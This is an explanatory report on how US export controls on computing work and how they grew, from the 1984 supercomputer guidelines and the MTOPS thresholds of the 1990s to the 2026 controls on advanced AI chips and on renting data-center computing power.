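# How US export controls on computing spread from supercomputers to chips, components and people

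## How US export controls work

United States export controls on computing are federal rules that require companies to get a government license before sending certain computers, chips, software or technical knowledge to other countries. During the Cold War, the rules covered computers ranging from supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, to many personal computers in the 1980s. Today they cover advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, the memory AI depends on, some of engineers' technical knowledge and, since November 19, 2026, computing power that data centers rent out. The perimeter of the controls is everything that needs a license at a given time. The government has widened it many times since the 1980s and narrowed it several times.

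Most of these rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR mostly cover dual-use items, which BIS defines as items with civil uses that also have uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A fast computer is a standard example because the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a warhead. The State Department controls exports of weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of nuclear reactor equipment.

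The EAR cover far more items than they require licenses for. Under *Part 734*, which sets their scope, they apply to almost every item inside the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. Most exports of these items do not require a license. "Subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has the authority to require one.

### Who decides

A company that needs a license applies to BIS. *Part 750* of BIS's regulations gives the agency nine days from registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, send it back, or refer it to other departments. The Defense Department mainly reviews items under national security and regional stability controls, and the Energy Department reviews items that matter for nuclear weapons. The State Department covers a broader range that includes missile technology, terrorism and sanctions. Each department has 30 days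 to recommend approval or denial with reasons, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, whose chair decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

All this is supposed to take at most 90 days, but it can take longer because the count pauses while BIS checks the buyer abroad, waits for the applicant to answer questions or consults another government.

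The officials who decide applications do not always write the rules. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on rented computing power, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

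### What triggers a license requirement

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items. Each entry has a code. In 4A003, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. Many entries apply only above a performance threshold. The threshold in 4A003 uses adjusted peak performance (APP), a weighted count of calculations per second. Entry 3A090, for advanced AI chips, uses total processing performance (TPP), which combines operations per second with the length in bits of each operation. Goods that match no entry fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

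Whether a listed item needs a license depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, which the exporter looks up in a table of countries. BIS's *Part 732* explains that an X in the cell for a given country and reason means the export needs a license. An exporter may therefore need a license to send a computer to one country but not to send the same computer to a neighboring one.

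Two other kinds of control apply regardless of an item's speed. End-user controls depend on who receives the item, and end-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with it. Unless a rule provides otherwise, both apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, which are not on the list. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. For goods made abroad, an official may give this notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days.

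Even when an export requires a license, the exporter may be able to use a license exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual license under set conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a license. Officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but weigh each one on its facts under case-by-case review, so two rules that cover the same chip can have very different effects.

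### One computer through the checks

Suppose that in December 2026 a company in Texas builds a server around eight AI chips, and a hospital in Lisbon orders one to read medical scans. The data sheet shows that the chips exceed the threshold in 3A090, so the server falls under 4A090, the matching entry for computers. The company then checks the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), such items need a license for three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, and now also for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Portugal is not among them, and the hospital's owner and purpose raise no concerns, so the server ships without a license.

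If the hospital is in Kuala Lumpur instead, the company needs a license unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files the required reports. The company also needs a license if the hospital is in Lisbon but belongs to a group based in Shanghai, even though the server never goes to China. The rules on advanced chips depend on where a buyer has its headquarters as well as where it is located, and China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo.

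The Entity List, kept by BIS, names foreign organizations that officials reasonably believe to be involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry sets out which items need a license and how officials will review applications, and BIS allows almost no license exceptions. If an entry covers everything subject to the EAR, even a slow office computer needs a license. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal.

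Suppose instead that the Lisbon buyer runs a data center and rents computing power to a company in Beijing. If the total computing power available to such customers exceeds 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centers, the sale needs a license, and officials review the application case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can later need authorization if the use of their computing capacity changes.

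The server might also be made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. It may still fall under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions, each covering its own combination of products and of destinations, users or uses. In most versions, it is enough that the factory's essential equipment, including testing machines, derives from specified US technology. Under a separate rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For one group of sensitive destinations, there is no minimum for foreign-built computers that exceed the APP limit and contain controlled US chips.

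Export controls can apply even when nothing is sold. Suppose the Texas company hires an Indian engineer and shows her controlled design documents for the server. This is a deemed export, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, and the law treats it as an export to India. Technology can also be released through conversation or by letting someone inspect equipment that reveals how it works. If the engineer later becomes a British citizen, BIS treats further releases to her as exports to Britain, even if she keeps her Indian citizenship, because it goes by the most recent citizenship. The rule doesn't cover published information or the results of research that scientists are free to publish.

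### Why regulators like performance thresholds

The Texas company in this example could read the speed of its chips off a data sheet, but it had to investigate the buyer's ownership, customers and intentions. Easy checks matter because exporters classify their own goods and are responsible for mistakes. A company in doubt can ask BIS, which has 14 days to reply, but BIS could not keep up if every seller asked about every product. A numerical limit gives the same result for any two sellers of the same machine, and a customs officer or a court can check that result later.

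End-use controls are harder to apply. An exporter selling to a foreign data center under the November 2026 rule is expected to keep records of how the center screens its customers and who owns them. If the center will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Liability usually depends on "knowledge". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), this standard limits companies' responsibility for what buyers do with their goods.

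The clarity of thresholds is also a weakness, because engineers can design products to fall just under them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American chip designers AMD and Nvidia have done this with products for China while keeping them useful for AI. Speed is only an indirect measure of military value, and it becomes a poor one once machines that were rare when officials set the threshold become common.

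### Five directions of growth

US export controls can expand to cover more items, places, parties and their owners, uses, and forms of access. A single package of rules can expand several of these at once. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the October 2023 package extended controls to less capable chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment (items), extended license requirements to 43 countries (places), and added 13 organizations to the Entity List (parties).

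Export controls can apply to companies that are not named on a restricted-party list because of who owns them. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule would automatically extend license requirements to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by certain restricted parties, individually or in combination. BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade agreement with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027.

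The November 2026 rule extended the controls to a new use, running a data center that serves companies from arms-embargoed countries, and a new form of access, renting computing capacity. Until then BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was outside the EAR because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the change a "logical extension of existing controls", since the same companies already needed a license to obtain the chips. WilmerHale calls it a significant policy shift. Both descriptions seem fair, because the restricted companies were the same as before but BIS had not previously treated renting as something it could license. Controls on people also concern access, because a deemed export passes on a capability without moving any equipment.

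Any of these expansions can be reversed. The November rule also dropped a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and a control on the trained parameters of AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though BIS had never enforced either.

### Growth by decision and growth by default

All the changes described so far came from new rules, each signed by an official, with a date and a text that critics can attack. The controls can also expand without a new rule, when a threshold stays fixed and better hardware exceeds it.

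Suppose the threshold for requiring a license is 100 units of speed, an ordinary office computer runs at 10 units, and speeds double every two years. New office computers will reach the threshold after about 3.3 doublings, or a little under seven years. They will then need a license even though the rules haven't changed and nobody meant to control them. Doubling the threshold to 200 units would delay this by only two years.

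Counting rules is therefore a bad way to measure how much the controls cover. If computers become ten times faster in seven years, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 only restores the original line between office computers and exceptional ones, though it looks like a tenfold loosening. Leaving the limit at 100 would tighten the controls, because they would then cover more ordinary computers.

Lists of names tend to cover less of an industry each year unless they are updated, because companies split, sell divisions and found new firms. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company on the Entity List, sold its Honor business in 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which could then deal with American suppliers again. The Affiliates Rule would reverse this trend for subsidiaries. Once it is in force, the restrictions will extend to any foreign firm that a listed company buys half of, without a decision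 by BIS.

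## Licenses for supercomputers, 1984 to 2001

When the United States first made special rules for supercomputers, few of the machines existed and only two countries made them. Cray Research, an American company, began selling them in the mid-1970s, and Japanese firms could build comparable ones by the early 1980s. Supercomputers were large, and buyers needed the maker's help for years to keep them running. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, credits these facts for the success of the controls until the mid- to late 1980s. A smuggled supercomputer was hard to hide or to use without the maker's engineers.

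During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris and kept a common list of controlled goods, and any member could block another's sale. Until the mid-1980s the United States required a license for nearly every computer going to a communist country.

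CoCom's rules did not cover sales to the rest of the world. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales to third countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes this as the first attempt by more than one country to control supercomputers specifically to prevent the spread of weapons. In the United States, the controls began as informal guidelines that a Commerce Department working group negotiated with American manufacturers. Japan set up a similar system, but American companies complained that Tokyo enforced it loosely and let Japanese firms sell where American firms could not. The two governments revised the agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994.

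Officials mainly feared that supercomputers would be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. A fast enough computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, so a government can check a warhead design without detonating it. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could build an arsenal this way without a visible test.

McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that simulations rely on codes and measurements from real explosions, which few countries have. Supercomputers are therefore most useful to a state that has already tested nuclear weapons and wants to improve them without further tests. In the 1990s that description fitted Russia and China, and the argument over computer exports was mostly about those two countries.

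### From 195 to 1,500 MTOPS

By the late 1980s, smaller machines were reaching speeds that only supercomputers had offered before. Companies did not know which of their products the guidelines covered, and exporters wanted the agreement to define a supercomputer in numbers. Congress wrote a definition into a 1988 trade law, setting the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) per second. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced this with thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 million, depending on the risk that the buyer's country posed.

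The next definition of a supercomputer used MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure comes from a machine's specifications and describes the most its hardware could do. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, cautioned in its testimony *Export Controls* (1998) that a buyer cannot tell from a higher figure how fast the machine will run a given program. Under a revised agreement with Japan, the two countries applied special safeguards to exports above 195 MTOPS, and in 1992 the Commerce Department adopted that threshold as its definition. Safeguards could include daily checks of a machine's usage logs and audits by an outside consultant.

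The new threshold of 195 MTOPS lasted about two years. By 1993 some American workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, had passed it, and their makers needed licenses for products they had never thought of as supercomputers. Computer companies had lobbied for looser controls during the 1992 election campaign, and the new Clinton administration agreed with them.

Accounts of what the Clinton administration did in 1993 and 1994 differ. Johnston writes that it raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in the autumn of 1993. McLoughlin and Fergusson give 1,500 MTOPS as the 1994 figure, and explain that Japan objected to Washington acting alone and refused to go above 1,500. Johnston credits the lower number to lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency that wanted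 a lower number would have found Japan's objection useful. Washington announced the 2,000 limit in 1993, but the 195 limit stayed in force until February 1994, and 1,500 then applied until January 1996.

Supporters and critics of export controls both cited licensing decisions from these years. In 1990 Cray asked for permission to sell a supercomputer to India. Officials reviewed the request for years, and the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own machine and begun to market it. Business groups cited the case as proof that controls create competitors. Opponents of proliferation replied that the delay had slowed India's covert weapons work, and that India had to build a machine because no other country would sell it one. Johnston reports both arguments. The first is easier to check, because the Indian machine existed, while nobody outside India could measure a delay in a secret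 program.

CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, relies on voluntary reporting, and no member can veto another's sale. After that, US limits on computers depended more on the government's own decisions and on the understanding with Japan.

### The Stanford study

In early 1995 a White House-led group of agencies ordered a review of the arrangement with Japan before that year's talks. For the review, the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) set out to replace bargaining over numbers with a method anyone could repeat.

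They started from three premises that any control on computers needs:

1. Some problems important to national security require very fast computers.
2. Countries that worry the United States have the scientists and the military organization to work on such problems.
3. The computers have features that make them possible to control.

The policy needs the first two premises to justify it and the third to make it possible to carry out. The study then turned the premises into a range of MTOPS values. If all three hold within some range, officials can set the limit anywhere inside it.

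The lower bound of the range is the speed below which the government cannot control computers, whatever its rules. To estimate it, the authors looked at the machines already in countries of concern and at how hard it would be to keep more out. They considered a computer's size, the number sold, the number of makers and distributors, and how easily an owner could add processors after buying it. They also allowed up to two years for the market in a new product to mature.

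Goodman, Levin and colleagues had already explained in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) why parts matter so much to this estimate. One co-author headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons center that would soon be central to the dispute. Manufacturers made standard microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, and a smuggler could carry tens or hundreds in a suitcase. Owners replaced broken ones instead of having them repaired, so they did not depend on the seller. Custom parts were easier to control because firms made few of them and they had no substitutes. Software could also be a barrier. Intel built one of its parallel computers almost entirely from ordinary components, but the hardware was nearly useless without the company's own communications chips and system programs.

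Goodman and colleagues therefore put the lower bound in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They gave little weight to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. Counting clusters fully would probably have raised the estimate.

The upper bound is the speed required by the least demanding important military application that lies above the lower bound. If officials set the limit higher, they release the machines needed for that application. The study examined nuclear weapons, code-breaking, the design of advanced conventional weapons, and computing in military operations. It found a group of research and design applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, starting at about 10,000, covered military operations such as detailed weather forecasting,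 battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles.

In mid-1995, the usable range ran from about 5,000 to about 7,000 MTOPS. A cautious official could choose a limit near the bottom, and one more concerned with trade could choose a limit near the top. The paper forecast that by 1997 the lower bound would pass the first group of applications, which controls could then no longer protect, and the range would move up to between 7,500 and 10,000 MTOPS. It forecast that by 2000 the lower bound would pass the second group as well.

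A range can still exist if some important applications need more powerful computers than those anyone can obtain. If none do, the lower bound has risen above the upper one and no limit works. A limit below the lower bound burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and the authors added that it damages the credibility of export controls in general. A limit above it can be enforced but protects nothing important, because every important application already runs on computers that anyone can obtain. In that case, they wrote, the government would have to question whether the controls should exist.

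They did not think this had happened yet but suspected it was close. They guessed that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable computers or would be able to by the end of the decade. Many important applications also depended on things that MTOPS does not measure, such as communication between computers. They advised the government to repeat the analysis at least once a year and to keep a list of applications that still required controllable machines, removing each one once ordinary hardware could run it. The list would justify the policy, which would end once no applications remained.

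The study had weak points, some of which it acknowledged. There was not enough time for a full review of applications, and the data were poor. The lower bound was a judgment about how hard control would be and did not include an estimate of its cost. The upper bound described what American laboratories did with fast computers, which is only indirect evidence of what Chinese or Russian laboratories would do with them.

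### Four groups of countries

President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, a month before Stanford published the study, and they took effect in January 1996. The rules sorted countries into four tiers by their record on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk that they would pass computers on. McLoughlin and Fergusson and Johnston describe the tiers as follows.

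| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa, several Eastern European countries | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, other former Soviet republics, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
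| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, with a presumption of denial |

The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 matches the start of the first group of applications in the Stanford study. The 2,000 limit for military buyers fits the study less well, because it is far below the level that the study called uncontrollable. Officials later told GAO that the agencies had agreed on 2,000 to be conservative, but they had no minutes or documents to show.

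The new limits rose faster than computer speeds. If chip speeds double every 18 months, the 195 MTOPS limit of 1992 corresponds to roughly 1,100 in January 1996, and both of the new limits for Tier 3 were well above that. Companies also applied for fewer licenses to export high-performance computers, with applications falling from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997 and approvals from 395 to 42. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms sent 77 such computers to China and 19 to India without an individual license.

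From 1996 the rules also made the exporter, rather than the government, decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, which determined which of a country's two limits applied. Officials now saw a sale between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS beforehand only if the seller suspected a military buyer. End-user controls like this are hard to apply, and this one depended on companies with a financial interest in the decision. China was particularly difficult because many state-owned firms there had close ties to the army.

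### American computers in weapons laboratories

The system failed publicly within about a year. In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for permission to sell powerful computers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, and the administration refused both. In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics, a California company that had bought Cray in 1996, had sold several machines to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. Press reports put the machines' speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer.

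Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. It also said it had not recognized the laboratory behind the formal name the customer had used, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Critics answered that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons facility, and that the institute described its weapons work on its website. According to Johnston, GAO estimated that the machines could deliver 9,000 MTOPS or more if the laboratory linked them together, which was above the limit for civilian buyers.

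A second Russian laboratory, Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, had obtained 16 IBM computers. Washington first demanded that Russia send them back. After two years of talks, Russia moved them to a new commercial computing center in the same city, which opened in October 1999. IBM's Eastern European subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid $8.5 million, then the largest fine of its kind.

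In the best-known Chinese case, US officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research center run by the Chinese army. A distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it there in 1997 without a license, and it came back to the United States that November.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, said that the IBM sale had broken perfectly clear rules. He was right about the law, so the cases are weak evidence that 2,000 or 7,000 MTOPS was the wrong threshold. They are better evidence against letting sellers judge buyers. Under the rules before 1996, a 4,500 MTOPS computer for Russia would have needed a license whoever the buyer was, and government officials could have looked up the institute's name.

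### The statute of November 1997

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which it passed in November 1997. The act kept the 1996 limits and added notification and inspection requirements. A company that planned to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first, even if it thought the buyer was civilian. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy department objected within 10 days, the company had to apply for a license. The Commerce Department also had to inspect each of these computers after delivery.

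Under the statute, the President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS notification level only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months. If chip speeds double every 18 months, they rise about 26 percent during such a wait. This delay was one reason that fixed thresholds in computer export law lagged behind hardware from then on.

Notification seems to have had little effect on exporters, who told GAO that it had not lost them sales. Reinsch said that agencies objected to about 15 or 16 percent of notices and that many of those companies then dropped the sale, for reasons he did not know. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that most of 938 proposed exports went ahead without a license.

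Inspecting exported computers was harder. American firms exported 390 computers that required a visit in fiscal year 1998. Officials had completed 104 of those visits, about 27 percent, and reported a favorable result each time. A visit could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but an embassy official without technical training could rarely tell what it was calculating or whether the owner had upgraded it. Reinsch estimated that a six-week trip to inspect 20 machines cost $30,000 to $40,000. He wanted his staff to concentrate on suspicious buyers and skip sites that a trusted company's repair engineer had visited two weeks earlier, but the law did not allow this.

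China allowed no such visits before 1998. In June of that year it agreed to consider requests, though each visit needed the Chinese government's permission.

### Which question comes first

Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired a subcommittee on proliferation, asked GAO to examine the reasoning behind the 1996 rules, and GAO reported in September 1998. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published the record of the hearing as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), which contains the decade's fullest argument about how to set a limit.

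Harold Johnson of GAO called the Stanford study a key element in the decision and found two faults in it. The first was a lack of evidence. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, but gave no data on how many existed in which countries or what it would cost to control them. It defined uncontrollability as a relation between the difficulty of control and the willingness of government and industry to pay for it. Cochran asked whether a computer could then be uncontrollable simply because nobody wanted to spend the money, and Johnson replied that one could read it that way. His colleague Jeffrey Phillips added that the researchers had admitted to GAO that their conclusion did not meet their own definition.

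Johnson thought the second fault more serious. The government had asked for an assessment of what countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan could do with these machines, but the paper did not include one, and nobody else had made one. The Defense Department maintained that it had taken the threat into account, but the documents it showed GAO described how the United States used computers for its own weapons. The National Security Council refused to meet the auditors. The Energy Department did not finish its study of nuclear uses until June 1998, more than two years after the rules changed. It found that the Chinese weapons program could benefit most, and that India and Pakistan, with data from their nuclear tests the month before, could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. About 85 percent of the computers exported under the new rules ran at 2,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

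In GAO's view, therefore, the limits had followed the market, and nobody had first established what harm the exports could do. Johnson argued that a government should first assess the risk, since without one there is no point in controlling a computer of any speed. If it finds a risk, it can weigh that against the cost of control.

GAO (1998) also rejected the claim that other countries would supply the computers that American companies could not export. It found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. The main foreign competitors were three Japanese firms, one German firm and one British firm. Germany and Japan had export controls much like the American ones.

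Seymour Goodman, the study's principal author, and his co-authors did not testify, but at the subcommittee's request he sent a written response, which the committee printed with the record. His team told GAO that the federal government did not have the information needed to make the missing threat assessment, and Johnson accepted this. They had recommended in 1995 that agencies collect that information. They rejected the criticism that the study lacked evidence. "We had a lot of empirical evidence," Goodman said in a news story that Nuri (1998) forwarded to a mailing list. He said their analysis differed from GAO's because it concentrated on the availability of American-built systems. Reinsch told the senators that computer companies had given Goodman's team confidential sales data that it was not free to publish. This may well be true, but others cannot repeat an analysis that relies on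 secret data, and the team had promised a repeatable method.

Reinsch's broader defense was that GAO had given the right answer to the wrong question. The traditional test in export law is foreign availability, meaning that producers abroad can supply a comparable product in sufficient quantity to make American controls pointless. He conceded that they could not. He preferred to ask whether licensing could keep a machine from a determined buyer. A weapons program needs perhaps ten computers, and it can get them from a reseller or build them out of standard chips. His staff had found computers above 2,000 MTOPS for sale on the internet from the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. Buyers could also upgrade a machine below the limit to 5,000 or 6,000 MTOPS by adding circuit boards. He showed the committee an IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail and due on sale in a year or so, that would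 exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself.

He also argued that events had confirmed the Stanford forecast. His figures only partly support this. Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so the mid-1995 estimate looks sound. They had sold only a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, which is weak support for the claim that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. Most of these machines were American. Cochran suggested that they could become widely available abroad only if Washington chose not to control them. Reinsch answered that controlling them would mean restricting sales to the country's closest allies, some of which did not enforce American rules on resale. Availability was therefore partly a result of American policy, though reversing that policy would have had serious drawbacks.

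Reinsch admitted that the administration had first asked what it could control and then what was dangerous, an order GAO disliked. He said a person could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, so a security review would find harm in selling PCs, but the finding would be useless because nobody could stop the sales. This argument is good for PCs but less convincing for a computer of 7,000 MTOPS, where the burden of control was uncertain and an estimate of the harm could have helped officials decide whether to impose it.

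He also argued that exports helped national security. The Defense Department needed the best machines but bought less than 10 percent of the industry's output, so it depended on companies that earned their research money abroad. He said the 1995 proposal had come from the Pentagon.

In April 1998, Goodman and Wolcott, with Patrick Homer, published *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They asked whether the three premises still held and where a limit could now be set. They wrote again that the government had provided little information about which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes, and their critics agreed on this point.

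### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives created a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The committee, whose mandate also covered computers, published a declassified report on May 25, 1999. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, it found that China was importing more high-performance computers and linking slower ones together to gain speed. Chinese private companies were hard to tell apart from state enterprises, so computers sold for civilian use could end up in military work. China's resistance to inspections had kept American officials from learning where the machines were and how they were used. The committee concluded that Chinese buyers had got around the controls and that Washington had enforced them poorly.

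The findings on clustering and ownership challenged the basis of the 1996 rules. The speed of each computer matters much less if a buyer can join several that fall below the limit, and the gap between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS has no practical meaning if nobody can tell a civilian buyer from a military one. The committee recommended testing computers for their potential in clusters before export, a yearly threat assessment by the intelligence agencies, and lower limits for China if it refused open inspections. It also wanted the United States to press other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies.

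The notification and inspection duties became law in November 1997 as Public Law 105-85, an act of the 105th Congress, before the Cox committee existed. Sales to Russian and Chinese laboratories prompted the statute, and the Cox report later made the case for going further. McLoughlin and Fergusson are therefore mistaken in writing that Congress passed the duties partly in response to the report. They name the 106th Congress, which took up the subject after the report came out and in October 1999 told the President to seek a better inspection agreement with China. This is probably the source of the confusion.

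The Clinton administration loosened the controls instead. It accepted that sales to China should be for commercial purposes, but said that neither China nor any other country would agree to inspections without notice, and that visiting every site was a waste. In July 1999 it announced higher limits for Tier 3, the first of several increases, and in 2000 it stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers there. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful measure of their speed remained. He kept them because the 1997 statute required it, and recommended that his successor ask Congress to repeal the statute's provisions.

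## When ordinary computers reached the limits, 1999 to 2006

The 1996 limits could work only while MTOPS figures ranked computers in roughly the right order and ordinary machines stayed well below the limits. By 2000, neither condition held. The Clinton and Bush administrations raised the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia five times between July 1999 and January 2002, and BIS replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

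### How the MTOPS figure was calculated

MTOPS was the unit for a quantity that regulators called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which the Commerce Department adopted in 1991. An exporter worked it out from a computer's specifications in three steps:

1. Find how many additions or multiplications each processor could complete per second at its fastest. This depended mostly on the clock rate, the number of cycles a processor runs through each second.
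2. Adjust for word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handles. The factor was one third plus the word length divided by 96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds.
3. Add up the processors, counting each one after the first at a discount, because processors that share work lose time coordinating.

A chip that runs at 500 million cycles per second and completes four 32-bit calculations in each cycle performs 2,000 million operations per second. Its rating is two thirds of that, or about 1,333 MTOPS. In the late 1990s chipmakers added circuits of this kind to home computers to speed up graphics and sound for games and video, which was part of the reason MTOPS ratings rose.

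CTP was calculated as if every part of the computer were busy all the time. In practice a processor often waits for data to arrive from memory, and processors working together wait for each other. Makers of traditional supercomputers spent heavily on fast memory and connections to shorten these waits, but this did little to raise a machine's CTP. GAO reported in December 2000 that the measure left out memory retrieval times, the methods of connecting processors and the speed of a computer's internal wiring. It also left out software, although tuning a program can double its speed.

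Some of these omissions were deliberate. BIS wrote in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A test of real programs would not meet most of these requirements. The government had to decide how much error to accept. In December 1997 officials, computer makers and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices and found that a machine's delivered performance could differ from its rating by up to a factor of two. They still thought MTOPS worked for a single processor and advised reviewing any measure every two years. By 2000 officials and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

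### Five increases in thirty months

The table gives the speed above which an American company needed a license to sell a computer to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country such as China or Russia. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
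| February 1, 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 10, 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2, 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The last increase took effect on March 3, 2002, according to the rule the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), now BIS, published that week.

The limit rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, doubling roughly every 15 months. If chip speeds doubled every 18 months, hardware became 16 times faster over the same period, and a limit that kept pace would have reached 112,000 MTOPS. By this measure the government loosened the controls overall. They first became tighter, however, because the limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, while hardware would have become about five times faster.

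Before raising the limit in August 2000, officials asked manufacturers which processors would go into mass production within six months. According to GAO, the manufacturers said that the fastest mass-market chip was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, that a 6,100 MTOPS chip was due that autumn, and that an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 would be widely available in early 2001. The government set the new limit at 28,000. Less than five months later it tripled the limit to 85,000, although no chip had tripled in speed in that time.

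The six-month wait in the 1997 statute made the system harder to follow, because it applied to the notification level but not to the license limit. A company that shipped a 20,000 MTOPS computer to Shanghai in November 2000 needed no license, but it still had to give notice, because the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. The statute also required inspections, and in January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress that about 700 were overdue. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to need controls, while Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

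By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit had still applied, companies would have needed licenses to sell many of them to civilians in China, and the fastest came close to the 1999 limit.

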